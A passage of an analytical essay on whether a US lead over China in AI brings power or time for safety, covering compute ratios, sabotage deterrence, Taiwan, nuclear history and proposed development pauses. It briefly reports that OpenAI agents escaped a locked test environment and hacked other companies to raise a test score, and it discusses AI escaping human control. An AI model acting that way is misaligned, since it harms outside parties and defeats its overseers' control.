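If AI compressed five years of such progress into one, the same nine months would be worth 24^3.75, or about 150,000.

But if Chinese developers learned the new methods immediately, faster progress would shorten the lead, and the factor would stay at about ten, the ratio of compute. Gaining a decisive advantage from a short lead therefore depends on secrecy at least as much as on chips.

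Even with an enormous advantage in software, the US would also have to overcome China's physical weapons. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that China had at least 600 nuclear warheads in January 2025. An attack that destroyed 99% of them would leave at least six. AI might help the US find missile launchers and submarines, but the US would also need sensors and interceptors that take years to build, and China could respond by building more missiles. Unless AI also made factories vastly faster, Chinese developers would probably have equally capable models long before these defenses were ready.

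Harithas compares the AI race to nuclear deterrence, in which the weaker side doesn't need parity. China could pool its chips for one developer, though he thinks this will get much harder as training runs grow to millions of chips.

### Sabotage by a rival that expects to lose

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argues that if one state sought control through superintelligence, its rivals would threaten to disable the project, and would do so if threats failed, rather than wait to see whether that state could dominate them. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. Rivals could begin with spying, then have insiders or hackers corrupt the training run, then attack the data centre's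 power and cooling, and finally bomb it.

A simple inequality captures the incentive. The rival prefers sabotage when

S < P × D

where S is what sabotage and the response to it would cost the rival, P is how much sabotage lowers the chance that the leader comes to dominate it, and D is how bad that would be. If the rival regards domination as close to the end of its regime, D is huge, and a small P is enough. A lead that is long and growing raises P. Anthropic hopes an "overwhelming" American advantage will deter aggression, but the more convincing that advantage looks in advance, the more reason China has to act before it arrives.

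The replies mostly concern whether this would work as deterrence:

- *Rivals may not see the danger in time.* A new algorithm is invisible from space. Harithas expects China to hide large clusters in industrial sites such as aluminium smelters, and thinks the US might discover major Chinese advances one to two years late.
- *Nobody knows where the line is.* In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney object that AI improves gradually, with no event as clear as a missile launch to respond to.
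- *Sabotage may only cause delay.* Tens of thousands of modern chips could train most of 2026's Claude models in about a month each, so a developer that lost one data centre could restart in another from a saved copy.
- *The attack could start a war.* Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND pointed out in 2025 that MAIM relies on preventive attack, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation. A state that must strike early to be safe has a reason to strike in any crisis.

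The delay objection is strongest against bombing and weakest against secret tampering, which might spoil months of work before anyone noticed. The objection about war supports both sides of the argument. Fear of American retaliation would deter China from attacking a data centre in Texas, but if China attacked anyway, the lead would have drawn the US into a war rather than making it secure.

MAIM is therefore doubtful as a stable system that keeps both countries safe, but it is much more convincing as a reason to doubt that a rival will passively accept a decisive disadvantage. Spying and hacking are cheap, both countries already do them, and neither requires agreement on a red line.

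### Taiwan's chip factories

TSMC makes Nvidia's chips and most of the world's other advanced processors. Most of its production is in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, and a blockade or invasion could cut off the new chips that the American advantage depends on. TSMC has begun production in Arizona, but not enough to replace Taiwan's output soon.

Chip controls may make a war over Taiwan slightly more likely by giving China less to lose. Because China can't buy TSMC's best chips, it would suffer less than the United States if the factories closed. But China still buys many ordinary chips from Taiwan, and a war would threaten its trade, energy imports and perhaps the regime. Those risks, along with nationalism and the military balance, surely matter more to Beijing than AI does.

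Closing the factories would also do little to stop an American AI project at the last minute, because the chips already in data centres would keep running. Suppose the US has 32 million H100-equivalents and China has 4 million, a ratio of 8 to 1. If American additions stopped and Huawei kept adding a million a year, the ratio would still be 6.4 to 1 after one year and 5.3 to 1 after two. China could therefore erode a long American lead by closing Taiwan's factories, but it could hardly prevent a breakthrough expected within months. The danger to the US grows with the length of the lead it plans on, because maintaining a lead for 24 months requires new chips throughout that period.

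### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The US tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. That 49-month lead was about twice the 24-month upper end of Anthropic's range.

The atomic monopoly gained the US less than one might expect. The bomb helped to end the war with Japan, and it probably made Western Europeans more willing to rely on American protection. The North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949 has outlasted the monopoly by more than 75 years, although the US would have been an attractive ally even without the bomb. But during the monopoly the Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy, backed a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin. President Truman responded to the blockade with an airlift. He also sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but they could not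 carry atomic bombs.

All three premises were doubtful. The US was slow to turn its capability into a usable force, with only about 13 bombs in mid-1947 and 50 a year later. The Soviet Union had a large army in central Europe as a counterweight. The Harmon report, a 1949 American military study, estimated that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill 2.7 million people and still not force a surrender. Truman also did not want to start another war, and without one the monopoly would end once the Soviet Union built its own bomb.

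American intelligence misjudged the length of the lead as well. In July 1949, the CIA considered mid-1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb. The Soviets tested one the following month, nearly four years earlier. Spies had helped by passing on the design of the Nagasaki bomb, which Soviet scientists copied.

In some ways, AI is more promising for the leading country than the atomic bomb was. A country can use an AI model every day without committing an act of war, whereas a bomb can only threaten or destroy. Once trained, a model can run in as many copies as the available chips allow, so it need not be scarce for years as bombs were. AI may also help build its successor, which bombs could not do.

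Other differences favour China. The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons during those four years, but a China that was 24 months behind would still have models equal or close to the American ones of two years earlier. It would also have nuclear weapons. Truman had more freedom to exploit his lead than an American president would have today, and he was still willing to do little with it.

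## Whether a lead buys time for safety

Even if a lead brings no lasting wealth or military power, it may give American developers time to make their models safe. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this argument to ChinaTalk in February 2025. He said that if the US and China are level at every stage, both have good economic and military reasons to keep going, and anyone who proposes an American safety law will be told that China would use the delay to jump ahead. If the US is two years ahead, it might spend six months on safety and still be in front. He wanted to widen the lead through export controls, because the other way to stay ahead is to develop AI faster, which leaves less time to be careful.

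This argument treats the lead as time that American developers could use for safety work. The right measure is the forward-looking gap, which is how long China would need to reach the American level if American developers stopped today. But the length of that gap is uncertain. CNAS estimates the present lead at three to 12 months, so a government that wanted to be sure of staying ahead could plan on only three.

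### What a 60 to 90 day wait would cost

In September 2026, Amodei called for slower development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building its successors. An incident at OpenAI also alarmed him. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test.

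His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law for frontier developers. Among other things, it would impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a much stronger new model to improve future ones, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. If American progress stopped completely during each wait and Chinese progress continued as normal, the waits would use up these shares of a lead:

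| | Six-month lead | 12-month lead | 24-month lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One 60-day wait | 33% | 17% | 8% |
| One 90-day wait | 50% | 25% | 13% |
| Six 60-day waits | 200% | 100% | 50% |
| Six 90-day waits | 300% | 150% | 75% |

The figure of six generations comes from Häggström (2026), who assumes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that Anthropic will build that many more generations of Claude before it can no longer stop its AI from taking control. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days per generation for itself, or 84 days over six generations. Häggström finds this hopelessly inadequate and thinks the company should stop.

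But progress wouldn't stop during a wait, because researchers could carry on with the previous model. The AI Futures Project has tried to model this. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives its median results for waits that start in January 2027 and apply to every improvement in models:

| | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
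| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 to 90 day waits | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day waits | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

These are medians of very wide distributions. If they are roughly right, even a six-month lead could give the US enough time for Amodei's proposal, so it would not need a lead of 12 to 24 months.

A simple formula shows why the waits cost so much less than their length:

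lead lost = w × (b − a)

Here w is the length of the wait, and a and b are the leader's and the follower's speed during it, as fractions of their normal speed. If AI help makes development 1.2 times as fast, a developer that lost all of that help would work at 1 ÷ 1.2, or 83%, of its normal speed. A three-month wait would then shorten the lead by half a month, and by less in practice because the developer keeps its older models. If AI did most of the research and the older models were only half as useful, the same wait would shorten the lead by a month and a half.

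As long as China continues at full speed, each month of US delay takes a month off the US lead. Waiting two or three months before a model starts to shape its successor would take little off the lead today, because it would barely slow development. The wait would still give testers time to look for dangerous behaviour in the model.

### Whether China would keep advancing

Chinese developers might slow down too. *America First*, a self-described speculative essay, suggests that developers outside the US may depend on the public capabilities of American models. If so, American companies could slow their releases together and keep their lead. The evidence on distillation gives this some support. If Chinese developers worked at 90% of their normal speed during a three-month wait and American developers at 83%, the US lead would shrink by only about six days.

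Amodei's waiting period, however, restricts research but not sales. A company that sold its new model during the wait would let Chinese customers use it for AI research that the company could not do. To prevent that, it would also have to delay the release, which would lose it revenue.

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, and that coordinated pacing need not end the US lead. With a lead of six to nine months, the US could delay that long and stay ahead only if China slowed down as well. Such a delay would use up even the 12 to 24 month lead Anthropic hopes for.

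Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any lead the US could plausibly have. He wants the US to pause research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would have the US resume as slowly as it could without losing, and a longer lead would still be useful then. So the value of extending the lead from six months to 24 depends heavily on how much time safety research needs. The extension is worth most if the research needs a year or two, but there is no good evidence for any particular number.

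### What present safety rules cost

Waiting periods are only a proposal. Existing state laws mostly require large developers to publish safety policies and report serious incidents, which costs very little. Scott Alexander estimates in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that a big developer might spend $25 million on testing for dangerous abilities, about a thousandth of the cost of training a leading model. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the total to about 1% of the training cost. He allows another 1% for the next round of rules, such as outside audits. A 10-to-1 American compute advantage would then fall to about 9.8 to 1.

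By the lag formula, that shortens the lead by a little over two days. Alexander also considers the possibility that he is off by a factor of ten and that there will be ten such burdens. If each of ten rules raised costs by 10%, the ratio would fall to 3.9 to 1 and the lead would shrink by 3.6 months, a serious loss. But the rules he discusses would cost far less than that.

Alexander's assumed training cost of at least $25 billion now looks much too high. A run of 10^26 FLOP, more than most Claude models of 2026 needed, would cost about $140 million at $2 per H100-hour, so $25 million of testing would add substantially to the cost of the final run. But it is only 0.15% of the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025. Developers spend most of their computing budget on experiments, so the comparison with total spending is fairer, and Alexander's conclusion still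 holds.

He adds that safety rules might even lengthen the lead. Stricter security makes it harder for China to steal models, and chips that report their location are harder to smuggle.

### Whether American companies would use the time

A lead gives a country time for safety only if its companies don't use that time to develop AI faster. No American developer is six months ahead of its American rivals, so a longer lead over China does little to ease the competition among them. Amodei responds that a law can bind all American companies, whereas nothing comparable binds the US and China.

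On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). The tools are for use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), so an employee could sign without wanting to slow down now. OpenAI endorsed the aim as a company.

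Developers have also given up some time voluntarily. OpenAI paused its model training after the July incident. Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI*. That delay is longer than the 14-day wait, but research continues in the meantime, and Lifland estimates that it will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

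The US government has been less willing. When President Trump agreed to an AI alert system with China in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He sees safety rules as a threat to the lead, contrary to Amodei's view that the lead lets the US adopt such rules. If American leaders think this way with a lead of six to nine months, they may still do so with a 24-month lead.

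Anthropic's own conduct is part of this dispute. On 18 November, shortly before the company's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety joined a coalition of scientists, legal scholars and technology leaders in signing *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control, of weakening its safety pledges, and of lobbying for rules that serve its own interests. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the physicist Max Tegmark. A few, such as Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, have commercial interests in AI.

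Amodei's second essay came out 12 days later and addresses the charge of racing. He writes that Anthropic's "race to the top" means setting an example that other companies copy, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He says the company has repeatedly given up revenue and parts of its commercial lead for its mission. But he concedes that being ahead accelerates the whole field. This concession matters because the same could be true of countries. If Chinese developers learn what is possible from a stronger American model, the US loses some of the time it gained by advancing.

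Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Amodei wants to help set the speed of a race his company is winning. A slowdown could benefit a front-runner, but the waiting period seems a poor way to protect one. It would apply to models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company that was only catching up might not have to wait at all.

### Whether seeking a lead makes the race worse

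Some critics reject the idea of a race. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the US can't simply stop while China continues, but asks what the US is supposed to lead in, for how long, and how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. He also sees a contradiction in Amodei's position. If AI may escape human control, the US can't assume that it will control the AI it builds first. Amodei could reply that this is why he wants time for safety, but that answers the objection only if the US uses the time for safety.

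The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that American concern about anyone misusing advanced AI turned into concern about China, and that this led to the October 2022 export controls. On this view, the controls helped create the rivalry that is now used to justify them. This has some merit, since the controls gave Beijing another reason to build its own chip industry and to suspect American motives, and a rival that expects to lose may turn to sabotage. But in 2017 China had already set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, so the US chip controls did not start the competition.

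Chinese officials describe the controls as an attempt to hold back their country's development and accuse Washington of stretching the idea of national security, but they also say they want to talk about AI safety. Xi Jinping proposed more cooperation on AI just before meeting Trump in Shenzhen in November (Stan, 2026, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*). Xi gives up little by calling for cooperation, and a slowdown would help the country that is behind.

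Some Chinese scientists have gone further than their government. In March 2024, Andrew Yao, China's best-known computer scientist, joined Yoshua Bengio and other Western researchers in proposing red lines for AI. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, which is close to what Amodei now wants to put into law. Alexander doubts that China's leaders share this concern. He thinks they don't really believe in superintelligence, because if they did, they would not accept being a year or two behind.

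### What the talks have produced

In early 2025, Amodei had heard that Chinese officials showed little interest when the US sent a delegation to discuss AI safety. He expected agreements to make things perhaps 10% safer, and thought that only compelling evidence of danger could achieve more. But during Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said they also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

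The channel is still mostly a promise, and neither side has agreed to slow down. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government has publicly said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. That is broader than the 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But Trump also told the summit he opposed global regulation of AI.

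The US had issued its rule on rented chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (CNA, 2026) reports analysts saying that the new chip restrictions would test the improved relationship. So far, the controls haven't stopped the two countries from talking, which counts against the strongest version of the claim that controls rule out cooperation. But they may have made a more ambitious agreement less likely.

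### Whether equals would find it easier to agree

If both countries promise not to build models above a certain capability, the leader reaches the limit first and has to stop while the follower catches up. The leader loses its whole lead, and the follower gives up nothing until it reaches the limit too. If the agreement instead freezes each country at its current level, the follower has to accept staying behind. Two equal rivals avoid this problem because the same limit stops both at the same time.

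Nuclear history offers some support for the view that rivals are more likely to agree to limits when they are roughly equal. The Soviet Union rejected international control of atomic energy while only the US had the bomb, and the two countries first limited their long-range missiles in 1972, when their forces were roughly equal. But they had already agreed to ban all nuclear tests except those underground in 1963, when the US had several times as many warheads.

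A longer lead would also make it safer for the US to sign an agreement with China. If China is two months behind and secretly breaks the agreement, it could be ahead before American intelligence notices. If it is 12 months behind, the US has most of a year to find out and respond, so it could accept weaker inspections. But a longer lead would give American leaders less reason to want an agreement.
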